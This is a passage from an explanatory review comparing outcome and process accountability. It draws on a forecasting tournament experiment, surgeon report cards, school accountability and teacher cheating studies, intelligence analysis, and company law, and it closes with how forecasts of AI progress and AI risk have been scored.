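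Chang and his co-authors thought process accountability might work better at first, but that outcome accountability would do better later. Good guidelines help beginners avoid common mistakes, while people who answer only for results should be freer to drop advice that isn't working and try something else. The researchers cited a flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in which pilots under outcome accountability improvised better than pilots under process accountability. They expected hybrid accountability to fall between the two.

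### Who took part

The experiment took place in the fourth season of a competition sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. From August 2014 to June 2015, forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would officially annex more Ukrainian territory before 1 January 2015. They gave probabilities, could write down their reasons and could change their forecasts until the question closed. The researchers scored each forecast for every day it stood and averaged the daily scores, so forecasters scored better if they were right early.

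The main comparison had 1,850 participants, of whom 94% had completed four years of higher education and 39% had competed the year before. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability, and to work alone or in teams of about 13 people who could share forecasts and reasons. Accountability had much the same effect on teams as on people working alone, so most of the results combine the two groups.

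| Group | Number of people | What they answered for | Scores they saw during the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 619 | Accuracy, whatever the method | Brier score each time one of their questions closed, about three times a month |
| Process | 609 | Quality of their method, whatever the accuracy | Process score once a month |
| Hybrid | 622 | Both, with equal weights | Both |

Process forecasters also learned the outcomes of their questions, but they did not see a detailed breakdown of their Brier scores until the season ended. The researchers assured them that bad luck on a question would not hurt their process scores.

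### The CHAMPS KNOW guidelines

Before learning what they would answer for, all these forecasters took a 90-minute online course. It taught ten pieces of advice under the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. One of the tournament's questions was whether the World Health Organization would report a confirmed case of Ebola in a European Union country before 1 June 2015. The right-hand column below shows how someone might have applied each piece of advice to it (these applications are invented):

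| Letter | Advice | Applied to the Ebola question |
|---|---|---|
| C | Find comparison classes and work out how often such events happen | Count how often earlier outbreaks reached Europe |
| H | Hunt for information | Read the latest case reports |
| A | Adjust forecasts for news and the passage of time | Lower the probability as the deadline nears without a case |
| M | Look for mathematical and statistical models | Find an estimate based on air travel |
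| P | Hold post-mortems on past forecasts | Ask afterwards which assumption was wrong |
| S | Select the right amount of effort | Spend less time once the answer is nearly certain |
| K | Know the power players, their goals and their limits | Find out which governments are flying infected aid workers home |
| N | Learn the norms and protocols of institutions | Check what the organization counts as a confirmed case |
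| O | Consider other perspectives, such as popular movements | Ask whether public fear will stop those flights |
| W | Allow for wildcards | Don't go all the way to 0% or 100% |

The researchers had good reason to base a test of process accountability on this advice. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reported that less than an hour of CHAMPS KNOW training had improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over four years of tournaments. Forecasters still use CHAMPS KNOW, and one winner names it as a main part of their method in Good Judgment's *Meet the Winners of the 2025 University Forecasting Challenge*.

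### How the process score worked

The process score ran from 0 to 100, with half the points for what forecasters did and half for what they wrote.

For the first half, Chang and colleagues searched the data from the three previous seasons for habits that went with accuracy. They settled on four counts:

- the average number of forecasts a person made per question
- the average number of links in each written explanation
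- the number of clicks on news stories within the tournament's website
- the number of explanations the person marked as "key comments"

The researchers took the logarithm of each of the four counts, put them on a common scale and weighted them equally. Because of the logarithm, going from two forecasts per question to four earned about as much as going from ten to twenty. The lowest scorer then received 0 points and the highest 50. For people in teams, the researchers added measures such as the length of their forum posts. Forecasters knew the general method but not exactly which habits counted.

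Other research also gave some support to the choice of habits. Using data from earlier seasons, Mellers and her co-authors found in *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) that people who deliberated longer and updated their beliefs more often were more accurate.

For the other half, forecasters from a different part of the tournament rated the key comments from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful), based on how much each comment helped with their own forecasts and how insightfully the writer had applied CHAMPS KNOW. They did not see the writer's name or probability. Each comment had about 11 raters on average. The researchers corrected for harsh and lenient raters and again scaled the results from 0 to 50.

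For the first three months, process forecasters received examples of highly rated comments. They received ratings of their own comments only after that.

### Accuracy under each kind of accountability

To measure each group's collective accuracy, the researchers averaged its members' forecasts on every question each day and scored the average. The table below covers 135 questions. Its last column shows the probability that someone would have to assign to the right answer every time, on questions with two possible answers, to get the same score.

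| Group | Brier score of the averaged forecasts | Equivalent probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |

The outcome group beat the process group by 0.23 standard deviations, and the hybrid group beat the process group by 0.15. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The outcome group's error was 16% lower than the process group's.

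The gap between individual forecasters was much smaller. Chang and colleagues estimate that the typical process forecaster scored 0.018, or about 5%, worse than the typical outcome forecaster, and the difference was barely statistically significant. When they measured error by the distance between forecast and result instead of its square, they found no clear difference between individuals.

The gap between the groups was about three times as large as the gap between their members, possibly because outcome forecasters disagreed with each other more. Averaging helps more when people disagree, because more of their errors cancel out. Suppose an event happens after two people gave it 50% and 90%. Their scores of 0.50 and 0.02 average 0.26, but their average forecast of 70% scores 0.18. If they had given it 60% and 80%, their scores would have averaged 0.20, and the average forecast would still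 have scored 0.18. If process accountability made people think alike, it would have hurt a group's accuracy more than its members' accuracy. This is speculative, since the researchers did not report how much each group disagreed, and the two analyses did not weight forecasts in the same way.

### How the gap grew

Individuals under process accountability and those under outcome accountability were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season. By the end, process forecasters were about 0.04 behind in the model's estimates. This is consistent with people under outcome accountability gradually learning what worked. The researchers had thought process accountability might give individuals an early lead, but it did not.

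In the averaged forecasts, by contrast, the gap between the process and outcome groups grew mostly over the life of each question, from about 0.02 on its first day to 0.06 on its last. It grew by only about 0.01 over the season. Outcome forecasters may therefore have been better at following the news on a particular question, which is a narrower skill than forecasting in general.

The growth looks larger when error is measured as the simple distance from the result, but forecasters can lower that error by exaggerating. If an event has a 75% chance of happening, a forecaster who honestly says 75% will have an average error of 0.75 (adding the errors for "yes" and "no"), while one who says 100% will average only 0.50. A group that became bolder over the season would therefore appear to improve even if it had learned nothing. The Brier score doesn't have this problem, so its smaller estimates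 of the growth are more reliable.

Even those are probably less certain than they look. The analysis of averaged forecasts used a separate score for every day, and a group's forecast usually changes little from one day to the next. If the model treated these scores as nearly independent, it overstated the precision of the estimated rate at which the gap grew.

### The group that answered for nothing

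Another group of forecasters, who were not accountable at all, averaged 0.411, while a separate comparison group with outcome accountability averaged 0.282. The difference of 0.49 standard deviations is about twice the difference between outcome and process accountability in the main experiment. Chang and colleagues took this to mean that outcome accountability improved accuracy about twice as much as process accountability did.

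That conclusion needs more caution than the rest. The unaccountable forecasters came to the tournament through press coverage, faced fewer entry requirements than people in the main experiment and used a different website. They also received no training and no feedback on their methods or results. Any of these differences could explain their poor scores. It is also unclear how these forecasters ended up in their group, because the researchers contradict themselves about whether they assigned them at random.

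Lack of training probably doesn't explain much of the difference. Some outcome forecasters in the main experiment did not take the course, and their averaged forecasts scored 0.269, slightly better than the 0.277 of those who did. This raises some doubt about the guidelines, but it does not contradict the 2016 finding if the course mainly corrects individual errors that averaging would remove anyway. It also weakens the old argument that outcome accountability fails because nobody tells people how to succeed, since a large group without the course did very well.

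### Persuading other forecasters

The one clear advantage of process accountability was that forecasters wrote more persuasive comments. Raters who read a comment could change their own forecasts and credit the comment for it. They did so after 10.6% of readings when the writer was in the process group, 9.9% in the hybrid group and 8.2% in the outcome group. Chang and colleagues had expected this, since people who must explain themselves have more reason to turn a hunch into an argument that others can follow.

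Persuasive comments can be wrong, so the researchers also checked whether readers' forecasts became more accurate. For example, a reader who moves from 30% to 20% on an event that doesn't happen improves her Brier score from 0.18 to 0.08. Readers became more accurate in 85% of cases. Process forecasters changed readers' minds more often, but the average improvement was about the same whichever group the writer belonged to. Some of the improvement may have had little to do with the comments, because questions generally get easier as their deadlines approach.

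The comments of process and hybrid forecasters also earned higher ratings for usefulness, mostly because they were longer and applied more of the guidelines. Forecasters with higher ratings tended to be more accurate (the correlation was about 0.27 in absolute value), which suggests that raters were not just rewarding length. In the bug experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues, by contrast, the amount of information in an explanation barely predicted accuracy. Perhaps trained raters who are forecasting the same events can recognize good reasoning to some extent, though their ratings leave most of the differences in accuracy unexplained.

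Whether better explanations make up for worse forecasts depends on how many people read the explanations. Suppose that each change of mind improves the reader's score by 0.10. Process accountability led to 2.4 more changes of mind per 100 readings than outcome accountability, so it would improve scores by about 0.0024 per reader. The writer's own forecasts were about 0.018 worse. If she writes one comment per question, she needs about eight readers before their combined gain outweighs her loss. An analyst whose reports circulate widely might have enough readers, but someone who forecasts only for her own use would not.

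People must also be willing to share what they know. *Knowledge Sharing*, a paper presented at an accounting conference in 2022, proposes that outcome accountability could make high performers more willing to share, because it draws attention to results they can feel confident about. The tournament doesn't settle this, because it mainly tested how persuasive comments were once written.

### Hybrid accountability

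Individually, hybrid forecasters were about as accurate as outcome forecasters, and their comments were nearly as persuasive as those of process forecasters. There was little sign that having two standards to meet made them neglect one or struggle to decide anything, as earlier researchers had worried it would.

However, their averaged forecasts were slightly less accurate than the outcome group's, and on the Brier score that gap also widened as each question went on. An organization that only wants the most accurate forecast from a large group should probably hold people accountable for outcomes alone, but there is a good case for the hybrid if it also wants to understand the forecast.

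Chang and colleagues tested only equal weights for process and outcomes. They suggest that the right balance depends on the people, the task and how reliably good methods lead to good results. The balance should arguably also shift during a season, since an evaluator learns more from outcomes as they accumulate.

### Why did outcome accountability win?

The obvious explanation is that people get better at whatever others judge them on. Outcome forecasters had reason to spend an extra hour improving their probabilities, while process forecasters could spend it polishing a comment. Holmström and Milgrom described this problem, in which rewarding one task draws effort away from another. The tournament's finding is still important, because organizations often adopt process accountability hoping that better methods will bring better results.

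Feedback is a serious alternative explanation for the outcome forecasters' greater accuracy. They received scores about three times as often as process forecasters, and accuracy scores are more useful than scores for method when learning to forecast accurately. The hybrid group can't separate the two explanations because it had both the frequent scores and a reason to care about them. A better test would give process forecasters their Brier scores as soon as each question closed, while still judging them only on method. If they then became as accurate as the outcome forecasters, the delay in feedback would explain the original gap.

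The process score may also have rewarded the wrong things. The four habits correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, when nobody earned points for them. If careful forecasters revised their estimates six times per question and careless ones twice, for example, you could tell who was careful from the number of revisions. But if revisions earn points, a careless forecaster can score just as well by repeatedly moving her estimate up and down by one percentage point. The score also fit poorly with the advice to select the right amount of effort, because forecasters earned more points for doing more of everything.

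Two facts count against this explanation. Forecasters didn't know exactly which habits earned points, so the score was hard to game on purpose. And people who reported using more of the CHAMPS KNOW guidelines were more accurate, to about the same degree in all three groups. If process forecasters had been ticking boxes, that link should have been weaker among them. Process forecasters were less accurate than outcome forecasters who reported using the guidelines equally often, so the guidelines themselves don't seem to be the problem.

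Dropouts could also have affected the results. Among people working alone, 22% of process forecasters left before the end, compared with 14% of outcome forecasters. If those who left were less committed, the process group would have looked better than it was, and the true gap between the groups would be larger. In teams, the dropout rates differed by only four percentage points.

The published version of the monthly letter to process forecasters first says they will be judged on the accuracy of their forecasts, but then describes only process scores. This may be a copying mistake. If forecasters did receive that wording, some may have been unsure what they were accountable for, which would probably have made the groups more alike.

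### How far the result extends

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they had only one chance to design each system. Critics could reasonably object that the process group had the wrong guidelines or got feedback too slowly, or that outcome accountability had an unfair advantage because it is simpler. They think process forecasters might have done better with detailed advice on how well they applied each guideline. Chang and colleagues add that process accountability may suit work that depends on coordination or work in which standard methods reliably produce good results.

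The tournament was close to ideal for learning from outcomes because it had more than 130 clear questions in ten months and forecasters soon found out whether they were right. The researchers leave open whether the result would hold with fewer opportunities to learn, and they consider the result most relevant to forecasts about one to two years ahead. Someone whose forecasts resolve decades from now, or never, gets little of the feedback that forecasters accountable for outcomes had in the tournament.

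The result also doesn't rule out the older worry that outcome accountability makes people defensive, because outcome forecasters never had to defend a choice they could no longer change. They knew from the start what they would be held accountable for, and they could abandon a bad forecast the next day without explaining why.

Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, analyzed the tournament together with eight other experiments, with 1,080 participants in total, and found no clear overall difference between the two kinds of accountability. In the six experiments with complex tasks, including the tournament, performance was 0.48 standard deviations higher under outcome accountability. In the three with simple tasks, it was 0.96 standard deviations higher under process accountability.

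This fits the tournament, and it also fits the phone experiments by de Langhe and his co-authors, in which process accountability helped only on the simpler task. But three experiments are few, and results varied greatly even among tasks of similar complexity. The published table also mistakenly swaps the sizes of the tournament's process and outcome groups and repeats those two numbers for an unrelated experiment on a computer simulation. If Sharon and colleagues used those numbers in their calculations, the simulation experiment has far too much influence on their result for complex tasks.

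That analysis includes the tournament, so it can't independently confirm the tournament's results. In 2021, Sluga knew of only a few replications, and none of them repeated the tournament, perhaps because doing so would take hundreds of forecasters and most of a year.

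## Records from hospitals, schools, intelligence agencies and company law

Nobody's career depended on a score in the forecasting tournament or the laboratory experiments. When more is at stake, people may respond in ways that experiments seldom allow. A surgeon can turn away a patient who might die, a teacher can correct pupils' answers after a test, and a company's directors can pay a bank to endorse their decision. Records from organizations show how common some of these responses are. But organizations rarely assign accountability at random, so it is harder to tell what caused the responses than it would be in an experiment.

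### Surgeons' death rates

In December 1990, New York State began publishing the share of heart bypass patients who died at each hospital. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for both hospitals and surgeons in November 1992. These "report cards" made surgeons accountable for outcomes. Both states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took hard cases would not look worse.

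Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give three reasons why surgeons might avoid very ill patients anyway. Surgeons know things about a patient that the state's database leaves out, such as how severe his diabetes is. A weak surgeon is also harder to tell apart from better ones if he treats healthier patients, on whom skill probably makes less difference. Finally, a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation. For example, an average surgeon who performs 100 operations with a true death rate of 2% has about a 5% chance of losing five or more patients.

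Surgeons who avoid very ill patients can improve their published figures while patients do worse. Suppose a surgeon sees 50 very ill patients, of whom 10% will die if she operates and 20% if she doesn't, and 50 healthier ones, of whom 1% will die if she operates. If she operates on everyone, the expected number of deaths is 5.5, a rate of 5.5%. If she turns away the very ill, her unadjusted rate falls to 1%, but expected deaths among all 100 patients rise to 10.5.

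In one survey cited by Dranove and colleagues, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier bypass candidates, though other surveys found little effect on decisions. Studies of New York's records found that care had improved dramatically, but they looked only at patients who had surgery, so they would have missed any harm to patients surgeons turned away.

Dranove and colleagues included such patients by studying older Americans who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. Surgeons have little influence over who enters this group, because a heart attack is an emergency. They compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards with the change in other states over the same period. The table gives their estimates in percentage points. "Sicker" patients had also been in hospital during the year before the heart attack,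 and the ranges reflect two assumptions about when New York's surgeons began to respond.

| Within a year of the heart attack | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | +0.8 to +1.4 | −0.1 to +0.2 |
| Returned to hospital with heart failure | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Returned to hospital with another heart attack | −0.2 to −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Died | +0.1 to +0.4 | +0.4 to +0.8 |

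The rise in heart failure among sicker patients is large, since only 9.4% of them would normally have returned to hospital for that reason. The evidence on deaths is weaker, and only the highest estimate is statistically significant. Sicker patients got less angioplasty, an alternative to bypass surgery that opens blocked arteries, but they did not get less bypass surgery in the main analysis. Hospital spending rose by about 4%.

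Report cards also led more of the severely ill heart-attack patients to go to teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues treat as a sign that patients found better care. They still conclude that the report cards left patients worse off, at least in the short run. Their results mostly held when they compared the two states only with three neighboring states. But only two states adopted this kind of report card, so something else that changed in both could explain part of the difference.

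### Paying hospitals to follow procedures

Hospitals can instead be judged on whether they gave the recommended treatment, such as aspirin for a patient who arrives with a heart attack. They then have less reason to avoid very ill patients, because giving aspirin to a very ill patient counts as much as giving it to anyone else.

From 2003 to 2009, Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, tested bonuses of up to 2% for the best-performing hospitals in an alliance called Premier. It judged performance mostly by whether hospitals followed recommended procedures, but also by a few outcomes. *Public Reporting and Pay for Performance in Hospital Quality Improvement* (Lindenauer et al., 2007) found that over two years, the procedure scores of hospitals in the program rose about 3 to 4 percentage points more than those of similar hospitals that only published their scores.

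The extra improvement did not noticeably reduce deaths. *The Long-Term Effect of Premier Pay for Performance on Patient Outcomes* (Jha and colleagues, 2012) compared 252 Premier hospitals with more than 3,000 others. At the start, about 12.3% of patients at Premier hospitals and 12.4% at the others died within 30 days. Six years later, the figures were about 11.8% and 11.7%.

The procedures could still have been useful. Suppose a treatment cuts a patient's risk of dying from 12% to 11%, and a hospital starts giving it to 97% of eligible patients instead of 90%. The death rate among those patients will fall by only 0.07 percentage points, or about one death per 1,400 patients. Once most hospitals follow a procedure, pushing them towards perfect compliance can't save many lives. The comparison hospitals also published their procedure scores, so the study tested the effect of adding money to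 process accountability rather than process accountability itself.

### Schools and their students' later lives

Surgeons' report cards may have failed partly because surgeons could choose their patients. Public schools have less choice over their students, but they can influence which ones count towards their scores.

In Texas in the 1990s, a high school's rating depended largely on the share of its tenth-graders who passed state exams. To avoid the lowest rating, a school needed a pass rate of 25% in each subject in 1995, and the standard rose by 5 points a year to 50% in 2000. If a school had enough students in an ethnic group, or enough poor students, that group had to meet the standard separately. Local newspapers printed the ratings, and a school with the lowest rating could face layoffs or closure.

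Pass rates rose quickly, but that is weak evidence of learning. Schools could drill students for the exam, and other research had found that scores on tests without consequences rose much less, or not at all. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016), in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, therefore followed almost 890,000 students into adulthood. Because the standard rose each year, some schools were safe at first and at risk later. The researchers compared students in the same school before and after it became at risk, taking account of their earlier test scores. The effects on students who had failed an eighth-grade exam were:

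| Outcome | School at risk of the lowest rating | School with a chance of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade math exam | +4.7 points | No clear effect |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Yearly earnings at about age 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

College degrees and earnings did not count towards the ratings, so schools had no reason to manipulate them. The gains in the middle column are therefore good evidence that pressure to avoid the lowest rating helped weaker students. But pressure to win a higher rating hurt similar students, even though schools were judged on the same exam in both cases. Deming and colleagues found signs that schools seeking the higher rating had classified more low-scoring students as needing special education, which kept their scores from counting towards the rating.

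Better schools might be more tempted to do this because they may need fewer exemptions to reach their target. A school where 76 of 100 students would pass can reach a required 80% pass rate by exempting five who would fail, while a school where 36 of 100 would pass must exempt ten to reach 40%.

A study of more than 54,000 students in South Carolina also found a long-term benefit for students at the worst-rated schools. *School accountability yields long-term gains for students* (Danelski, 2025) describes how Eren and colleagues compared schools that barely fell into the lowest rating with schools that narrowly avoided it. Students at the lowest-rated schools were about 12% less likely to be arrested as adults. A working paper on the same research, *School Accountability, Long-Run Criminal Activity, and Self-Sufficiency*, also reported in its abstract that fewer of them relied on welfare,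 but according to Danelski, the published study found no significant effect on welfare use.

Average benefits across whole school systems may be modest. Mansfield and Slichter, whose abstract appears in Lewis (2024), *Knowing Youth*, estimate that a typical program with high-stakes tests in seven grades added 0.1 years of schooling. They found no significant effect in the labor market in most of their analyses.

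### Teachers who changed the answers

Outcome accountability can also lead people to falsify the outcome. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for signs that teachers or administrators in Chicago's public schools had cheated on standardized tests between 1993 and 2000. They searched for classrooms where scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where many students gave the same unlikely series of answers. Either sign can have an innocent cause, but the two seldom occur together unless someone has cheated.

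The researchers estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. This is probably too low, because their method caught only 4% of cases when they altered real answer sheets to imitate a teacher who corrects three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class.

In 2002, the school system let Jacob and Levitt retest more than 100 classrooms under supervision a few weeks after the normal test. In classrooms they suspected of cheating, the average gain in reading over the previous year had been 28.8 points, twice the city average of 14.3. On the retest it fell to 12.6. In classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers, the average gain was 20.6 points on the first test and 21.1 on the retest. So some teachers had produced large gains honestly, and a second test could be used to identify them.

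Cheating also increased when the incentives to cheat grew. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students reached national norms in reading, and it soon began holding back some students with low scores. In classrooms well below average, the chance of cheating on a given test, normally about 1.1%, rose by roughly 0.4 percentage points after the probation policy and 0.65 after the policy of holding students back. It did not rise in stronger classrooms. The stakes for teachers were modest, since the city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during the period.

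Jacob and Levitt think better test security could prevent most of this cheating at low cost. Teachers who gave the test to their own students were about 50% more likely to cheat, so having someone else give it might be a first step. But Jacob and Levitt doubt that any school system can anticipate every way of gaming its scores. They cite evidence that schools served students more calories on test days.

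### Intelligence agencies and accountability ping-pong

Critics often judge intelligence agencies by a few spectacular failures, whereas schools have new test scores every year. Critics blamed US agencies for failing to connect the evidence before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then for reading too much into weak evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) call this alternating blame "accountability ping-pong". They argue that it changes how readily analysts raise an alarm but doesn't make them better at recognizing real threats.

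An invented example illustrates the difference. Suppose an analyst must identify which governments are unstable. Evidence of instability follows a bell curve for each kind of country, and the two curves overlap:

| Analyst | Share of unstable governments she flags | Share of stable governments she flags |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 69% | 31% |
| More willing to warn after critics blame her for missing a coup | 84% | 50% |
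| Less willing to warn after critics blame her for a false alarm | 50% | 16% |
| Better at reading the evidence | 77% | 23% |

Blaming an analyst for one kind of error leads her to make more of the other kind, and only greater skill reduces both. Blame also gives agencies a reason to write estimates that nobody can prove wrong. Tetlock and Mellers point out that readers may take "quite possible" to mean anything from a 10% to a 70% chance.

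The official rules for US intelligence analysts mainly hold them accountable for process. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards of "tradecraft", the methods analysts should follow. According to Tetlock and Mellers, the 2007 version required analysts to describe how reliable their sources were, express uncertainty properly, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. One standard did call for accurate judgments, with the caveat that accuracy is sometimes difficult to establish. A 2015 revision made forecasts less vague by attaching probability ranges to common terms, such as 55 to 80% for "likely".

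Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to go further and score numerical forecasts for accuracy, partly because scores would show which training and management practices work. Agencies already had managers' ratings of analysts' methods, so they could check whether analysts with high ratings went on to make better forecasts. The ratings might predict accuracy poorly, for instance because managers favor analysts who agree with them.

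Scores would also discourage analysts from exaggerating threats to get attention. If an analyst thinks an attack has a 10% chance but reports 40%, her Brier score will be 0.18 worse on average. Officials who find even a 10% risk intolerable can then defend that view openly instead of pressing analysts for a higher number.

There are serious objections to scoring forecasts. A forecast of an attack will look wrong if it leads the government to prevent the attack, and nobody can score a forecast that assumes a policy the government never adopts. Tetlock and Mellers also expect some managers to inflate their teams' scores by adding easy questions or reclassifying errors as "almost right". They cite managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who earned bonuses only if profits rose from the year before, and who shifted the timing of shipments and payments to make sure they did. Supporters of scoring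 answer that a rough measure with known faults is better than none. This argument seems sound for questions that analysts' reports can hardly influence, such as who will win a foreign election, but much weaker for warnings meant to prompt action.

### Does good tradecraft predict accuracy?

The available evidence tests Directive 203 only indirectly. Tetlock and Mellers wrote in 2011 that no evidence showed that the "structured analytical techniques" taught to all trainees had the benefits their teachers assumed. In the forecasting tournament, highly rated explanations were only a modest sign of accuracy. The raters judged how useful a comment was for a specific forecast rather than checking it against a list of standards.

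A rating can't predict accuracy well if raters disagree about it. In *Better Together*, Marcoci and colleagues (2019) had 15 people rate 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems, using criteria based on Directive 203. Individual ratings were unreliable even after training, but averages were much more reliable, and the researchers recommend using at least three raters. Averaging helps because it reduces independent error. For example, if real differences between reports accounted for 40% of the variation in single ratings and independent error for the rest, real differences would account for 67% of the variation in averages of three ratings. But agreement among raters doesn't show that following the standards improves forecasts.

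### Company directors and the business judgment rule

US courts judge company directors mainly by process. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision would benefit the company. Unless a plaintiff overcomes that presumption, for example by showing gross negligence or a conflict of interest, the directors aren't liable even if the decision loses a lot of money.

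One argument for the rule is that it protects directors from outcome bias in judges. Another is that liability for losses would make directors too cautious. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of earning $100 million and a 40% chance of losing $50 million. Shareholders would gain $40 million on average, but a director who might personally have to pay for the loss and would receive little of the gain would probably reject it.

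*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) shows that a court can judge a decision's process separately from its outcome. The directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, agreed to sell it for $55 a share, 48% more than the last closing price. They decided at a two-hour meeting after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom. They had not read the merger agreement or seen any study of the company's value. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent, despite the premium shareholders received.

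The court sent the case back for a hearing on the shares' fair value, and the directors would owe damages only if that value was more than $55 a share. Liability therefore depended on the process and damages on the result, which resembles hybrid accountability. The parties settled for $23.5 million.

The following year, Delaware allowed companies to protect their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and many did so. The case also encouraged boards to buy "fairness opinions", in which an investment bank states that the price of a deal is fair. An opinion can help directors who have not made up their minds, but others can buy one just to have it on file. The bank may also earn most of its fee only if the deal goes ahead. If careful and careless boards all obtain these opinions, a court cannot judge how carefully a board decided by whether it has one. Critics of process accountability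 warn that procedures can become rituals in this way.

Managers may also choose an option they think is second-best for the organization because it protects them if something goes wrong. For example, a manager might think that a small supplier has a 90% chance of delivering on time and a famous one only 80%, but choose the famous one because nobody will blame her if it is late. Artinger and colleagues (2019), in *C.Y.A.*, call these choices defensive decisions. Most of the managers they asked in a public administration said that at least one of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been defensive.

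The survey relies on managers to remember such choices and admit to them, and some may not. It also doesn't show which kind of accountability they were protecting themselves from. The manager in the example fears a bad outcome, but choosing the famous supplier protects her because it makes her process look sensible.

### The kind of accountability and the size of the stakes

The two hospital programs differed in more than what they measured, so their records don't establish that outcome accountability makes people game the system while process accountability makes them comply without much benefit. New York published the names of individual surgeons, and one bad year could end a career. The Premier program offered small bonuses to whole hospitals that had volunteered to take part. Surgeons might have been just as defensive if the state had published a list of those who broke procedural rules,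 and hospitals might have reacted calmly to being judged on death rates if only a small bonus had depended on them.

The school studies have the same problem. In South Carolina, the lowest rating was based on results, but it also brought state oversight, a compulsory improvement plan and the threat of new leadership. Students' later lives may have improved because of any of these. In Texas, schools at risk of the lowest rating and schools with a chance at a higher one used the same exam, but the effects on weak students were opposite. Knowing that an organization uses outcome accountability is therefore not enough to predict how people's behavior will change.

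A health system could separate the effect of the type of accountability from the effect of the bonus size by randomly assigning hospitals to four groups. Two groups would be accountable for their procedures and two for their risk-adjusted death rates. In each pair, one group would be offered a large bonus and the other a small one. Researchers would also have to follow every patient who might need treatment, including those the hospitals turned away.

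## Judging people who forecast AI progress and AI risk

The tournament of 2014–15 suited outcome accountability because forecasters soon learned whether they had been right. Some forecasts about AI are like that, but many are not:

| Kind of forecast | When an evaluator can score it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores and revenue | Within a year or two | How well will the best AI do on a set of coding problems by December? |
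| General AI | Perhaps in decades | When will machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? |
| Extinction | Never usefully | Will AI wipe out humanity by 2100? |

Nobody will be left to score a forecast of human extinction if it comes true, and an evaluator learns little from humanity's survival. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, another gives 20%, and an evaluator thinks each is equally likely to be right. If humanity survives to 2100, the evaluator should raise the probability that the first forecaster was right from 50% to only about 55%.

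### Forecasts that have come due

In 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity, as *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes. By mid-2025, 38 of their 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each group had given to what actually happened:

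| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

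Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change will score well in most years, but it can't identify the rare year when something does change.

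Experts seem to keep underestimating AI. The Institute reported in 2026 that recent test scores suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Over nine months, experts and superforecasters on its current panel also raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026).

People who follow AI closely have done better at forecasting AI test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half of these people expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

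| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
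| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the tests, but they expected about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. Epoch's article notes that two people can predict the same test scores but disagree about how much those scores mean. Scoring their predictions can't show which of them is right about general AI.

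### Forecasters who grade themselves

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. In the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the story, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. They concluded that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the pace in the story, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

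The 65% depends on several choices the authors had to make:

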